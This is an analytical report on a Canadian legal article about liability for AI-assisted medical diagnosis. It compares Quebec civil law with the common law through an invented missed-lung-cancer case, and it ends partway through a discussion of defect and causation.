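# Bourassa Forcier, Khoury and Vézina on liability for medical AI in Canada

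## The article, the two legal systems and the case of Ms. Lafrance

When a physician relies on software and reaches a wrong diagnosis, an injured patient may seek compensation from the physician, the hospital or the software supplier. In Canada the patient's prospects depend partly on the province, because Quebec has a civil code and the other provinces follow judge-made law. In July 2020 three Quebec law professors, Mélanie Bourassa Forcier, Lara Khoury and Nathalie Vézina, worked through such a case under both systems in *Liability issues for the use of artificial intelligence in health care*.

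Bourassa Forcier, Khoury and Vézina argue that existing Canadian law is "sufficient, in most cases" for those who develop or use medical AI to work out who would be responsible for what if the technology caused harm. This is a claim about predictability. They do not claim in the abstract that the law compensates patients well, and a legal system could let everyone work out in advance who would pay and still leave many injured patients with nothing. Their claim is also a forecast, since none of the court decisions they cite concerns AI, and they concede in their conclusion that Canadian courts have yet to confirm how the old rules will apply.

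### The authors and their two texts

Bourassa Forcier and Vézina taught at the Université de Sherbrooke and Khoury at McGill University, and each specialised in a different part of the problem. Bourassa Forcier directed Sherbrooke's master's programmes in health law, according to CIRANO's *Mélanie Bourassa Forcier appointed Deputy Commissioner of Ethics and Regulations* (2020). Khoury, then an associate professor, had written *Uncertain Causation in Medical Liability* (2006), which McGill University describes as a study of how scientific uncertainty affects proof of causation in English, Canadian, French and Quebec law. Vézina co-wrote the 2013 edition of *Les obligations*, which McGill University calls a classic of Quebec private law in *Publication of a new edition of "Les Obligations"* (2013).

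The article takes up five pages of the summer 2020 issue of the *Dalhousie Medical Journal*, a student-run, peer-reviewed publication that dates from 1936, according to its *About the Journal* page. The authors wrote for physicians and wanted to reduce uncertainty about liability, which they believed was making the medical community reluctant to adopt AI.

An earlier, longer version came out in April 2020 as *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a working paper from CIRANO, a non-profit research centre in Quebec. Its first part covers the same ground as the article, often word for word. Its second part is about AI assistance at home and includes the story of Mr. Bloom, a 75-year-old diabetic whose companion robot falls on him and breaks his leg. The abstract also includes the question of whether a different liability regime would promote AI innovation based on recognised best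 practices, and the closing discussion covers special strict liability for AI manufacturers and no-fault insurance. None of this appears in the article. The same three authors published a separate piece on home-assistance tools in 2022, which McGill University lists among Khoury's publications.

The article also adds material, mainly a fuller discussion of what patients may expect of an imperfect tool and advice to AI promoters against unrealistic marketing. This report follows the article because it is the later text, and cites the working paper by name for points found only there.

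### Common law and civil law

Department of Justice Canada's *Where our legal system comes from* traces the division to colonial history, in which English common law came to prevail everywhere except Quebec, which kept a system of French origin. Common law is the body of rules that judges build up through precedent, in which decisions in earlier cases guide later ones. In Quebec, a court looks first to the Civil Code, a comprehensive written statement of general rules, and then checks earlier decisions for consistency. "Civil law" can also mean private law as opposed to criminal law, but here it always means the Quebec system. Both systems appear below only in their private-law role of deciding when one person must compensate another.

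A patient who sues a physician in a common law province relies on negligence, the wrong of causing harm by failing to take the care owed to another. In Quebec, the patient typically relies on a contract with the physician. That contract imposes an obligation of means, which means the physician must use reasonable means to reach a proper diagnosis but does not promise a correct one. The article presents the elements of the two claims as closely similar.

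| Element | Common law provinces | Quebec civil law |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship | A duty of care, which normally arises as soon as the physician attends to the patient | Usually a contract between physician and patient |
| Wrongful conduct | Breach of the standard of care | Fault, here a failure to meet the obligation of means |
| Injury | Harm to the patient | Harm to the patient |
| Causation | The harm resulted in fact from the negligence, and harm of that type was reasonably foreseeable | The harm was the direct and immediate result of the fault |
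| Standard of proof | More likely than not | More likely than not |

In a claim against a physician, the test for wrongful conduct is practically the same in Quebec civil law and the common law, though the terminology differs. A court asks whether the physician showed the skill, diligence and judgment of a reasonable physician in the same circumstances, and it commonly hears expert evidence on what accepted practice was. The authors cite two Supreme Court of Canada decisions for this, *Lapointe* from Quebec and *ter Neuzen* from British Columbia.

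The balance of probabilities means "more likely than not", which York University's *Benhaim v. St-Germain* (2016) describes as 50% plus one. This standard acts as a threshold in cases of delayed diagnosis. In Bourassa Forcier, Khoury and Vézina's example, a patient must show that prompt treatment would have given her a better than 50% chance of survival. On this approach, a patient whose chance would have been 40% has not proved that the delay caused her death, however careless the physician was. Judges need not demand scientific certainty, though. In a 1991 Supreme Court decision summarised by Alexi, a legal research company, Justice Gonthier distinguished legal from scientific causation and allowed judges to weigh facts, statistics and presumptions together.

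In a real Quebec lawsuit, a patient's family proved fault and still lost. Marc Émond, who did not smoke, died of lung cancer at 47. His spouse, Cathie St-Germain, sued his physicians for $3,780,000 for failing to investigate a nodule that appeared as a shadow on an X-ray in November 2005. The physicians replied that the cancer was already too advanced for recovery. According to the case summary in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Albert Benhaim et al. c. Cathie St-Germain*, the trial court found the physicians at fault but held that causation was unproved, and the Court of Appeal set that decision aside. meadowlakeNOW's *Top court sides with two doctors in Quebec malpractice case* (2016) reported that the Supreme Court then sided with the physicians. Khoury had published a commentary on the Court of Appeal's judgment in 2015. It is odd that the article never cites the case, since the article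 is also built around a missed lung cancer.

A patient normally has no contract with the AI company, the article's term for the firm that develops and supplies the tool. In Quebec she would therefore rely on extra-contractual liability, the Civil Code's rules for harm between parties without a contract. Some of these rules impose strict liability, under which she must prove a safety defect rather than fault. A product has a safety defect if it does not offer the safety "which a person is normally entitled to expect". The manufacturer may raise the development-risk defence, that nobody could have known of the defect given the state of knowledge when it supplied the product. In the common law provinces, the patient would have to prove that the company was negligent.

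### Ms. Lafrance and Dr. Knapp

Bourassa Forcier, Khoury and Vézina test the law on an invented case. Ms. Lafrance, aged 70, sees her regular physician, Dr. Knapp, about a bad cough. He orders a CT scan, which shows a four-millimetre nodule in her left lung. They assume that the accepted standard of care for nodules under five millimetres is a follow-up scan every three months until the nodule reaches ten millimetres. They cite no clinical guideline for this protocol, though much of their argument about fault depends on it.

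Dr. Knapp does not follow it. With its cost and his duty to control health spending in mind, he uses a new AI tool that combines deep learning, which trains layered networks on large amounts of data, with radiomics, which extracts many numerical features from medical images. Relying on the tool, he tells Ms. Lafrance straight after the first scan that she does not have cancer. Six months later she returns, feeling unwell. A second scan shows that the nodule has grown to fifteen millimetres, and a biopsy finds a malignant tumour. By the time treatment starts, her prognosis is bleak.

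In the working paper, the tool lets Dr. Knapp "see genetic mutations" linked to malignant tumours. The article omits that detail, which is sensible because a CT image does not show genes. At most, software can estimate from the image whether a mutation is likely.

The story leaves causation more open than it first appears. Under the protocol, Dr. Knapp would have ordered another scan at three months. The nodule grew from four to fifteen millimetres over six months, so at three months it would have measured 9.5 millimetres if it had added the same width each month, or about 7.7 if it had grown by a constant proportion. Both figures are below the ten millimetres at which the routine scans stop. The next scan would have been at six months, when Dr. Knapp found the tumour anyway. A careful physician might well have reacted to such fast growth at three months, and an expert witness would probably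 say so, but Bourassa Forcier, Khoury and Vézina do not say what the protocol requires in that case. They also do not say how advanced the cancer was at the first visit, though they acknowledge that such uncertainty can make causation hard to prove in cancer cases.

Other facts that a court would want are missing too: who bought the tool, what error rate the company disclosed, and whether a regulator had authorised it for this use. The authors handle the first by discussing Dr. Knapp and the hospital as alternative buyers. From the story they draw three claims:

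- **Ms. Lafrance against Dr. Knapp**, for relying on the tool in place of the protocol. The authors consider fault arguable.
- **Dr. Knapp, or the hospital if it bought the tool, against the AI company**, under their contract. The authors doubt that an ordinary misdiagnosis counts as a defect.
- **Ms. Lafrance against the AI company**, without a contract. They think she would probably fail unless the tool had actually malfunctioned or the company had made it negligently.

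Ms. Lafrance does not have to choose between defendants. If Dr. Knapp's fault and a defect in the tool both caused the harm, a court could hold each defendant liable to her for the whole amount. Common-law lawyers call this joint and several liability, and Quebec lawyers call it solidary liability. If she sued only one defendant, that defendant could then claim the other's share. Bourassa Forcier, Khoury and Vézina also ask whether a physician or hospital could one day be liable for failing to use AI.

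### "Weak" AI, "strong" AI and the black box

The working paper sorts AI by "reasoning level" before it turns to the case of Ms. Lafrance. "Weak" AI, which the authors equate with machine learning, learns from existing data. "Strong" AI, which they equate with deep learning, also creates data, sometimes by trial and error. Their example is a robot that is ordered to fly by flapping its wings, fails with the wings at 90 degrees, and adjusts them. They call this learning unsupervised and describe its process as a "black box" with "hidden layers".

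Computer scientists would not recognise this division. Machine learning covers methods by which a program improves from data, and deep learning is the kind of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. "Strong AI" usually refers either to a machine that really has a mind or, more loosely, to one with general human-level ability, and a program that reads scans is neither. The flying robot illustrates reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own attempts, with or without a deep network. Unsupervised learning, by contrast, is the search for patterns in unlabelled data. Hidden layers are the layers of a network between its input and its output.

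The classification also fits the authors' own case badly. The working paper places most AI apps in the machine-learning category, but Dr. Knapp's tool uses deep learning, so it would count as "strong". Yet a developer could train such a tool entirely on existing scans with known diagnoses, and it would then create no data in the authors' sense. The article omits the scheme and says only that deep learning is a subset of AI, which is correct.

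The distinction between weak and strong AI matters little here, because none of the three claims depends on it. Dr. Knapp's liability depends on whether he handed over a judgment that he should have made himself, and the authors compare the tool to a colleague whose advice he might seek. The contract claim depends on the terms of supply and on the difference between a defect and a known limitation. Ms. Lafrance's claim against the company depends on what safety people may expect, or on negligence. The distinction matters more in the working paper's discussion of home robots. There, the authors ask who has custody of a machine that acts autonomously, and they suggest that a manufacturer could more easily invoke the development-risk defence for deep learning.

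The black-box problem bears on the Lafrance case. A deep network may give an accurate answer without a usable explanation of how it reached it. According to the working paper, tracing how deep learning generates its data can range from complex to impossible, which may make liability for a defect hard to establish. The article's central distinction on the company's liability is between an inherent error rate, which does not make the tool defective, and a malfunction that distorts or omits essential data, which does. Ms. Lafrance or Dr. Knapp must therefore show which of the two produced the wrong answer on one particular scan. Testing the tool again on the same image, or comparing its results on many others, might reveal a fault even if nobody can follow its internal steps. But this requires experts and access to the software, and the patient starts with neither. The article keeps the requirement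 to prove an actual defect but omits the working paper's explanation of why such proof may be hard to get.

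## When physicians and hospitals are liable for using AI, or for not using it

In her claim against Dr. Knapp, Ms. Lafrance must first prove their relationship, which is easy because he is her regular physician. The main dispute is about what he should have done when a scan showed a four-millimetre nodule and a tool detected no cancer.

A wrong diagnosis does not by itself make a physician liable. In *St-Jean v. Mercier*, a 2002 decision quoted in Alexi's *The importance of a good practice in the assessment of negligence*, the Supreme Court of Canada warned against judging a professional by the result. Under *Lapointe* and *ter Neuzen*, which Bourassa Forcier, Khoury and Vézina cite for the reasonable-physician test, a court judges the physician only by the medical knowledge available when he exercised his judgment, according to Alexi's *The standard of care of a doctor*. The tumour that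 Dr. Knapp found six months later therefore does not prove that he was careless at the first visit.

Bourassa Forcier and colleagues combine two complaints in their case for fault: Dr. Knapp omitted the three-month scan, and he delegated his duty to diagnose to software. Both happen in their story, but a physician could do either without the other, and only the omitted scan clearly caused a delay.

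### The colleague and the pharmacist

Under Bourassa Forcier, Khoury and Vézina's argument, Dr. Knapp should have treated the tool like a colleague's advice, using it as one input to a decision that remained his. Vanessa Gruben, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, took a similar view of a hospital tool in Nunnelley, Goldenberg and colleagues' *Machine MD* (2023). She said a professional who relied solely on the software and ignored the patient's other signs might be liable.

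Canadian case law offers Ms. Lafrance some support. Courts forgive honest errors of judgment, but only if the physician exercised judgment. Mondaq's *An error in clinical judgment requires actually exercising clinical judgment* quotes a court that found negligence where a physician had not used the "scientific means and facilities open to him" and had skipped basic tests for a brain haemorrhage. Ms. Lafrance could make the same argument against a physician who had a CT scanner available but did not order the second scan.

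The comparison with a colleague is weaker than it looks, though, because it depends heavily on which colleague the tool resembles. Family physicians routinely act on a radiologist's report without reading the scan again, and nobody calls that delegation. If the tool resembles a radiologist, Dr. Knapp did something ordinary. However, a radiologist also owes the patient a duty of care and can explain a finding when asked, while a deep network has no legal duties and may offer no usable explanation.

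Even reliance on a human specialist has limits. Khoury (2015), in *Commentaire d'arrêt : St-Germain c Benhaim*, recounts the case of Marc Émond, the non-smoker whose family lost in the Supreme Court. His family physician, Dr. Benhaim, told him his second X-ray was normal, although the radiologist had suggested another in four months. Dr. Benhaim had also not checked the file, which held reports of chest X-rays from 1994, 1998 and 1999. The trial judge found both Dr. Benhaim and the radiologist at fault.

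Dr. Knapp also weakened his position by telling his patient, Ms. Lafrance, that she did not have cancer. Imaging alone cannot establish with certainty whether a nodule is malignant, according to Jassar, Adams and colleagues (2022) in *The future of artificial intelligence in medicine*. They describe software that compares a nodule with large sets of confirmed cases and gives a risk score. If Dr. Knapp's tool worked this way, it gave him a probability, which he reported to her as a fact. That is better evidence that he surrendered his judgment to the software than the fact that he consulted it.

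Bourassa Forcier, Khoury and Vézina draw their second analogy with pharmacists, who use software to flag incompatible drugs. They write that Quebec has "long" recognised that pharmacists can be liable if they rely solely on the software and do not read the patient's file. They cite *Bélanger*, a December 2014 decision of the disciplinary council of Quebec's order of pharmacists. A disciplinary council decides whether a member broke the profession's rules. It does not award compensation, and it can punish a careless pharmacist even if the patient was not harmed. *Bélanger* therefore helps to show that relying on software can breach a professional duty, but it has no bearing on the injury and causation that Ms. Lafrance must also prove.

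A pharmacist can check the software by reading a file already at hand, but Dr. Knapp would have had to order another scan. He could not check a radiomic analysis by looking harder at the image, since such tools extract features that people do not see. The analogy between the two jobs therefore works only if a careful physician would have ordered another scan.

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, offers a more precise test, though for English law. She imagines a clinician who stops investigating because an AI tool failed to flag a brain tumour. If an official body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) had recommended the tool, she argues, relying on it would seem reasonable at first sight. That reliance is harder to defend if the clinician used the tool outside its intended scope or on a kind of patient for whom it had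 not been validated. When the stakes are grave and there is no discernible reason for the tool's output, the clinician may have to investigate further by conventional means.

Because cancer is serious and a repeat scan was available, Dr. Knapp would probably do badly on this test unless a comparable Canadian body had endorsed his tool. Berz's questions are also easier for a court to answer with evidence than the question of whether software resembles a colleague.

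### If accepted practice required no early scan

Actual guidance called for much less follow-up than the scan every three months that Bourassa Forcier, Khoury and Vézina assume. *Guidelines for Management of Incidental Pulmonary Nodules* (MacMahon, Naidich and colleagues, 2017) revised the recommendations of the Fleischner Society, an international group of chest-imaging experts, and raised the minimum nodule size for routine follow-up. An Ontario hospital posted the resulting table as *Fleischner Society 2017 Guidelines* (2024). For a single solid nodule under six millimetres, the table lists no routine follow-up for low-risk patients and an optional CT scan at twelve months for high-risk patients.

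Under that standard, Dr. Knapp did not have to order a scan at three months. A careful physician without AI could have sent Ms. Lafrance home and, at most, booked a scan for the following year. Ms. Lafrance would still have felt unwell at six months and come back, and the second scan would have found the same fifteen-millimetre nodule. The complaint about the omitted scan therefore fails. The complaint about delegation still applies to Dr. Knapp's method, but the method did not affect the outcome.

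Ms. Lafrance would have three ways to rescue her claim:

- **Infection.** The guidelines do not apply to patients with a suspected infection, whose nodules need closer follow-up, according to Massachusetts General Hospital (2017). She came in with a bad cough, and the authors do not say what Dr. Knapp made of it.
- **Risk assessment.** The Society of Thoracic Surgeons' *Fleischner Society Recommendations for Follow-Up of Lung Nodules* makes follow-up depend on the clinician's own view of the patient's cancer risk. If Dr. Knapp left that to the tool, he skipped a step that the guidelines gave to him. This helps her only if the right answer would have led to an earlier scan.
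- **False reassurance.** If she ignored worsening symptoms for weeks because he had told her she was clear, his statement delayed the diagnosis even though no scan was due.

Bourassa Forcier, Khoury and Vézina can fairly make this assumption, since they state it openly and experts would have to prove local practice in a real trial. But their finding on fault depends more on the protocol they invented than on the AI. Without that protocol, most of the claim would fail, even with the same software.

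### Causation and the 50% line

Even if Ms. Lafrance proves fault, she must still show that a proper diagnosis would probably have prevented her injury. The figures below are invented and assume that she dies, that her death is a loss worth $400,000, and that late treatment gave her no chance of survival.

| Chance of survival with prompt treatment | Award under the Canadian rule | Award if courts paid for the lost chance itself |
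|---|---|---|
| 60% | $400,000 | $240,000 |
| 45% | Nothing for the death | $180,000 |

A difference of fifteen percentage points separates full compensation from none. Bourassa Forcier, Khoury and Vézina express the threshold as a better than 50% chance of survival with prompt treatment, but this is reliable only when almost no one survives with late treatment. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients survive with prompt treatment and 20 with late treatment, and that those 20 would have survived either way. Prompt treatment would have saved 40 of the 80 who die after late treatment. The chance that the delay killed any one of those 80 patients is therefore exactly 50%, which is not enough for compensation.

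In practice, the parties usually argue about the stage of the cancer. Khoury reports that the expert evidence in the Émond case put five-year survival at 60–80% for stage I lung cancer and 40–60% for stage II. The trial judge put the chance of survival at 10–15% for stage III and under 1% for stage IV. The family's experts placed the patient at stage I or IIA in November 2005, when the radiologist first saw the nodule, while the defence expert placed him at stage III or IV. Nobody could determine the stage directly because the physicians had not ordered the scan that would have shown it.

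The family's experts also testified that 78% of lung cancers found by chance are at stage I. Two of the three appeal judges held that the trial judge should have inferred causation from this figure, because the physicians' fault had destroyed the better evidence. Khoury praised their judgment as bold and skilful. The Supreme Court disagreed with the two judges in 2016. The lawyer Belinda Bain explains that a trial judge may draw such an inference but does not have to. The judge was also free to give the 78% figure no weight, according to a digest in Law Times. Ms. Lafrance could ask for the same inference, but two judges could hear identical evidence, decide it differently, and both be upheld on appeal. That is a problem for Bourassa Forcier, Khoury and Vézina's argument that the parties can usually work out responsibility in advance.

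The rule against paying for a lost chance comes from *Laferrière v. Lawson* (1991), which also involved a patient who did not know she had cancer. Nijjar recounts the case in *Lessons from Laferriere v. Lawson*. In 1971 Dr. Ray Lawson removed a lump from Mireille Fortier-Dupuis's breast. The biopsy showed cancer, but he never told her. She found out in 1975 and died in 1978. The trial judge found fault but no causal link and awarded nothing. The Quebec Court of Appeal awarded $50,000, mainly for the lost chance.

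The Supreme Court rejected that basis for the award, with only Justice La Forest dissenting. According to Khoury's *Le juge canadien, anglais et australien devant l'incertitude causale* (2014), the patient's chance of survival was below 50% at the time of the fault. Justice Gonthier accepted that a court might compensate someone for a lost lottery ticket, where only chance determines the result. He refused to treat illness the same way, because a disease has identifiable causes even when doctors understand them poorly.

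Khoury writes that common law courts now treat the question as closed, even though *Laferrière* drew on an extensive review of civil law scholarship. Alexi's *The court's decision on causation* describes a judgment in which Justice Sharpe applied *Laferrière* to a patient who had lost a leg. She could not recover for the loss because the evidence showed only that prompt care would have given her a chance of saving the leg.

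English judges have been more divided. In *Gregg v. Scott* (2004), a missed cancer had reduced a man's chance of surviving ten years without illness from 42% to 25%, and the House of Lords rejected his claim with two judges dissenting. Lord Nicholls, who dissented, thought an all-or-nothing rule was suitable for deciding what had happened but irrational for deciding what would have happened to a patient later. Baroness Hale, in the majority, worried about adding proportional awards to that rule. Patients whose chance had been above 50% would still receive full compensation, and those below it, who now receive nothing for the lost chance, would receive a share. If proportional awards replaced the rule altogether, patients who now receive full compensation would lose part of it. Acharya (2019) defends the Canadian position, arguing that lost-chance awards would undermine the coherent treatment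 of litigants.

Hale's objection is a good reason not to add lost-chance awards to the present rule, but it is less persuasive against replacing that rule, particularly for software that repeats a mistake. If the same faulty tool delays treatment until it is useless for 100 patients, each of whom had a 45% chance of survival with timely treatment, about 45 die because of the delay, but no family can recover damages for a death. If each patient's chance was 60%, the delay kills about 60, and the families of all 100 can recover damages. Total compensation under the present rule is therefore too low in the first case and too high in the second.

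Ms. Lafrance might still receive some compensation if her chance was below 50%, for example 45%. In *Laferrière* the Supreme Court awarded $7,500 for reduced quality of life and $10,000 for psychological harm, and the trial judge in the Émond case awarded $70,000 for anguish and frustration. The working paper does not mention these smaller awards, which would rarely justify the cost of a trial by themselves.

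### Liability for not using AI

Bourassa Forcier and colleagues also consider liability for not using AI. If using AI becomes the norm in good practice, for instance in reviewing test results, a physician or hospital that doesn't use it could be liable to a patient who proves that the omission caused her injury. In support, they cite an estimate that preventable "adverse events" in acute-care hospitals kill as many as 23,000 Canadian adults a year. That figure covers errors of every kind, so it does not show how many deaths AI would prevent.

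The legal reasoning is sound, and Gruben says much the same in *Machine MD*. But it leaves early adopters in a difficult position. Dr. Knapp risks liability today for replacing accepted practice with AI, a later doctor may risk it for keeping to the old practice, and nobody announces when the norm changes. More generally, Berz explains that if custom alone defines reasonable care, anyone who innovates takes a legal risk, even when the innovation helps patients on average. The safest course in the meantime is to use AI in addition to the protocol, but this removes the saving that attracted Dr. Knapp to AI.

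In Berz's view, a duty to use a tool requires regulatory approval, endorsement by a body such as NICE, and enough transparency for clinicians to know the tool's scope, data and limits. She rejects the idea that the norm should change as soon as software becomes more accurate than physicians. Once a tool meets all three conditions, a clinician who does not use it should have to explain why. Good explanations would include a patient outside the tool's design or a patient's informed refusal, but unease alone would not be enough.

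One of Berz's reasons is that a tool that outperforms the average physician may not outperform the physician in the case. This is a good argument about causation, because the patient must show that the tool would have caught what this physician missed, but a poor one about breach. As Berz herself explains, negligence law uses an objective standard that does not adjust to individual ability, so a physician cannot defend an omission by claiming to be better than average.

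Berz's argument from opacity is stronger, but it depends on the current state of AI validation. Physicians prescribe drugs without knowing the details of the trials because they trust the standards those trials had to meet. Berz replies that AI validation does not yet offer comparable assurance. If it did, much of her case for requiring an explanation of each output would weaken, although clinicians would still need to know which patients the tool had been tested on.

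On accuracy alone, there is already a serious argument for expecting physicians to consult AI. Berz cites a recent Max Planck study of more than 40,000 diagnoses across 2,100 realistic written cases, in which groups of AI systems were more accurate than 85% of the doctors. Mixed groups did better still because humans and AI made different mistakes, which favours the paper's view of AI as a colleague over Dr. Knapp's use of it as a replacement. But written cases come with the relevant facts already selected, and Berz also cites studies in which widely used hospital models missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries.

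Bourassa Forcier, Khoury and Vézina also say that case law suggests a hospital's liability is likely to be limited if it lacked the funds for AI. They cite a 2013 article by Kouri and Régis on section 13 of Quebec's health services statute, which limits access to care. Kouri and Régis ask in their French title whether the section is a real way out or a simple warning, so the point was at least open to debate. The statute does not apply elsewhere in Canada, where, according to Jassar and colleagues, courts consider the setting and the available resources when they define reasonable care. A rural physician whose hospital has never bought a tool could hardly be careless for not using it.

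### The hospital's own responsibilities

In the working paper's analysis of medical decisions, the hospital appears only as a possible buyer of the tool and a possible defendant for not using one. This leaves out most of what a hospital does with software. In *Machine MD*, Gruben distinguishes two ways a hospital can be liable in negligence. It is liable for its own negligence, such as failing to vet a tool, monitor its use or train staff, and for the negligence of its employees, including nurses. It is not usually liable for the negligence of physicians, whom courts tend to treat as independent contractors.

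If a hospital had bought Dr. Knapp's tool, Ms. Lafrance could therefore have a claim against the hospital without showing that it was responsible for him. She would ask who had tested the software on patients like her and who had told physicians about its error rate. In *Part 2* (Hendry, 2025), an article produced in partnership with her firm, malpractice lawyer Jan Marin says she expects more claims of this kind. She also points out that many AI systems log their inputs, outputs and user interactions. Such a log could show whether Dr. Knapp saw a warning and what he did next.

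A cardiac arrest predictor from SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, shows why these institutional choices matter. Anna Goldenberg, one of its developers, described it at a workshop in October 2022. It was meant to predict arrests in intensive care from signals that bedside monitors already collect. The unit has about 100 arrests a year, and Goldenberg estimated that checking 30 beds every five minutes would produce about 30,000 false alarms a year.

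At roughly 3.15 million checks a year, the model would raise a false alarm on fewer than one check in a hundred. Yet staff would face about 82 false alarms a day, and even if the model caught every arrest, there would be 300 false alarms for each true alarm. Goldenberg feared that clinicians would start to ignore the system. Her team changed the tool's purpose, and it now scores the risk of deterioration over a two-hour window.

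Suppose a hospital had kept the original alarm and a nurse had ignored an alert that mattered. A patient could sue over the nurse's mistake, and the hospital would be liable as the nurse's employer. The better claim would be against the hospital directly, for installing an alarm that led its staff to disregard it. The colleague analogy is little help here, since nobody consults an alarm that interrupts them hundreds of times a week.

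According to Goldenberg, the physicians who use the tool know that it makes mistakes and accept that they are ultimately responsible for treatment decisions. This matches what Bourassa Forcier and colleagues recommend, but workshop participants disagreed about whether it was realistic. One thought it "somewhat mythical" that physicians in a busy intensive care unit would weigh all the data, remember the tool's limits and reach their own judgment. Others replied that over-reliance on the tool should count as a breach of the standard of care.

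The physicians' acceptance also covers only treatment, so it does not settle who sets the alarm threshold or who checks that the model still works after the hospital's patients or equipment change. Participants worried that some hospitals would adopt AI without the money or expertise for this continuing work. A lack of funds may excuse a hospital for never buying a tool, but it is a much weaker excuse for buying one, telling staff to use it and then no longer checking it.

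## When the AI company is liable

If Ms. Lafrance wins damages from Dr. Knapp or the hospital, whichever of them bought the tool will want the AI company to cover some or all of the amount. Ms. Lafrance may also sue the company herself. Only the buyer has a contract with the company, so the two claims can end differently even though both concern the same wrong answer about her scan.

### The buyer's claim under the contract

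Bourassa Forcier and colleagues start with what the company promised in the contract. They expect most contracts to carry a warranty against defects, either written into the contract or imposed by law. Without a warranty, the buyer must prove that the tool was defective and that the defect breached some other promise in the contract. Either way, they think the claim would probably fail, because a missed cancer is a foreseeable result of the tool's limits.

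In a Quebec sale, the legal warranty covers latent defects, which are hidden faults that make goods unfit for their intended use, or so much less useful that the buyer would not have paid the price. The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *ABB Inc. v. Domtar Inc* (2007), about a $13.5 million industrial boiler. Eighteen months after the paper company Domtar put it into service, tests found 6 leaks and 764 cracks. The trial judge called the cracking a design feature, since the boiler still worked. The Supreme Court held it was a latent defect, because Domtar would not have bought that design had it known the risks. The manufacturer had recorded such problems with other customers in internal memoranda.

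Bourassa Forcier and colleagues cite this case on waivers and the manufacturer's expertise, but it also bears on their distinction between a limitation and a defect. The test is how much use the buyer loses, judged by the buyer's reasonable expectations, and a supplier cannot avoid this test by calling a weakness inherent. The Court protected manufacturers in one respect by holding that a better version does not make the earlier one defective, so Dr. Knapp could not win just by pointing to a more accurate rival product.

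The Court also recognised three types of defect, and Dr. Knapp's tool could have any of them. A corrupted installation would be a material defect, which affects one copy. A model that regularly misses small nodules would have a functional defect, which lies in the design. The defect would be "conventional" if Dr. Knapp had told the company he meant to use the tool in place of follow-up scans and it was unfit for that.

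Quebec law eases the buyer's burden of proof. If goods from a professional seller malfunction too early compared with identical goods or goods of the same type, article 1729 creates what Mondaq's *The excavator lost its mind but the Court of Appeal did not* calls a "triple presumption": that a defect existed, that it predated the sale and that it caused the damage. This presumption suits excavators better than software, because every copy of a model has the same flaws. Comparing identical copies would reveal only a fault in one installation, so the buyer would have to compare the tool with competing products to expose a bad design.

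The warranty may not apply, because suppliers usually license software instead of selling it. In a two-part 2023 bulletin, *Québec's Product Liability Laws And Artificial Intelligence*, the law firm Fasken likens a licence to a rental and concludes that the rules on sales do not normally cover it. Fasken also doubts that a software developer is a "manufacturer", although the Quebec Court of Appeal once gave that label to a farm business because of its control over production. In 2022 a Quebec judge authorised a class action against the makers of the video game *Fortnite* and suggested that product liability rules could apply to a game, but did not settle the point.

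Bourassa Forcier and colleagues treat the tool as a product without discussing this problem. This is a serious omission in an argument about predictability, because whether the tool is a product also determines whether a Quebec patient can use strict liability or must prove fault.

### When a careful physician owes a warranty

The working paper mentions a rule that could make Dr. Knapp liable even if he followed the protocol and used the tool properly. Under article 2103 of the Civil Code, a physician whose device malfunctions owes the patient the same warranties as a seller of that device. For the diagnosis itself, he owes only an obligation of means.

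In practice his exposure is probably small. The patient must prove a malfunction, so an ordinary miss would not be enough. Fasken's *What you need to know about product liability laws Quebec* (2020) explains that a seller owes damages on top of the price only if he knew of the defect or could not have been unaware of it. The law presumes this knowledge in professional sellers, but not in people who do not usually sell such goods. A physician uses diagnostic software but does not sell it. If a court accepted the comparison to a non-professional seller, he would owe Ms. Lafrance only the price, which for a publicly insured visit is probably nothing.

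A court might instead class the physician as a professional because he uses the tool in his work. He could then try to show that a reasonable physician would not have discovered the defect, which the Supreme Court of Canada considers easier for a non-specialist than for a manufacturer. He could also pass the claim on to the AI company. If the hospital had supplied the tool, he could argue that the hospital owed the warranty. Bourassa Forcier, Khoury and Vézina do not discuss these possibilities in the working paper. They tell physicians that they owe a warranty, but address its extent only later, when discussing home robots.

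### The patient's claim and the argument from known error

In the common law provinces, Ms. Lafrance must prove that the company was careless in making the tool or in informing its users. Sarabdeen (2026) argues in *AI product liability under EU and Canadian laws* that this is difficult with AI because several parties may have designed and updated the system, and finding the flaw takes detailed expert evidence.

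Quebec's rules favour her more. Article 1468 of the Civil Code of Québec makes a manufacturer liable for injury that a safety defect causes to a third person. The same rule covers suppliers and distributors who sell the product under their own name, so she might be able to sue someone local even if the developer were abroad. Under article 1469, a safety defect can lie in the product's design, manufacture or presentation, or in a lack of sufficient information about its dangers.

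Bourassa Forcier and colleagues still expect her to lose in both systems unless something unusual went wrong. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. No diagnostic tool is right every time, and neither is any physician.
2. As a tool's error rate becomes known, it shapes the safety that people may expect.
3. A product is defective only if it is less safe than people may expect.
4. A wrong answer therefore does not prove a defect.
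5. So the company is liable only for an actual defect such as a malfunction, for negligent manufacture, or for failing to warn users about the tool's limits.

The first and third steps are sound, and the fourth follows from them even without the second. If the standard is not perfection, one error is not enough to prove that a tool fell below it. The fifth is acceptable only if "actual defect" includes bad design. A tool can run exactly as its developers intended and still miss too many cancers because they trained it on the wrong scans. Article 1469 covers that case, but the paper's only example is a malfunction that distorts or omits essential data, so a reader could easily conclude that a tool that runs as intended is never defective.

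The second step is the weakest. Bourassa Forcier, Khoury and Vézina acknowledge that it makes accountability depend on how much people expect. Taken literally, it would reward a company whose products had a poor reputation. The words "entitled to expect" partly prevent this, since people may be entitled to more safety than they have learned to expect.

### A tool that misses 3 cancers in 100, and one that misses 10

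Suppose, using invented figures, that a company says its tool misses 3 of every 100 cancers. If the tool does miss 3, and Ms. Lafrance's is one of them, Bourassa Forcier, Khoury and Vézina's argument works well, because the tool did what the company said it would. If it misses 10, it is much less safe than the company led people to expect, and she has a good case that it is defective.

The patient must also prove that the defect caused her own misdiagnosis. A tool that performed as promised would miss 30 of 1,000 patients with cancer. The table is based on the assumption that the tool would miss those same 30 with or without the defect.

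| Actual misses per 100 cancers | Patients missed per 1,000 | Misses above the promised 30 | Chance that a given miss is one of the extra ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| 10 | 100 | 70 | 70% |

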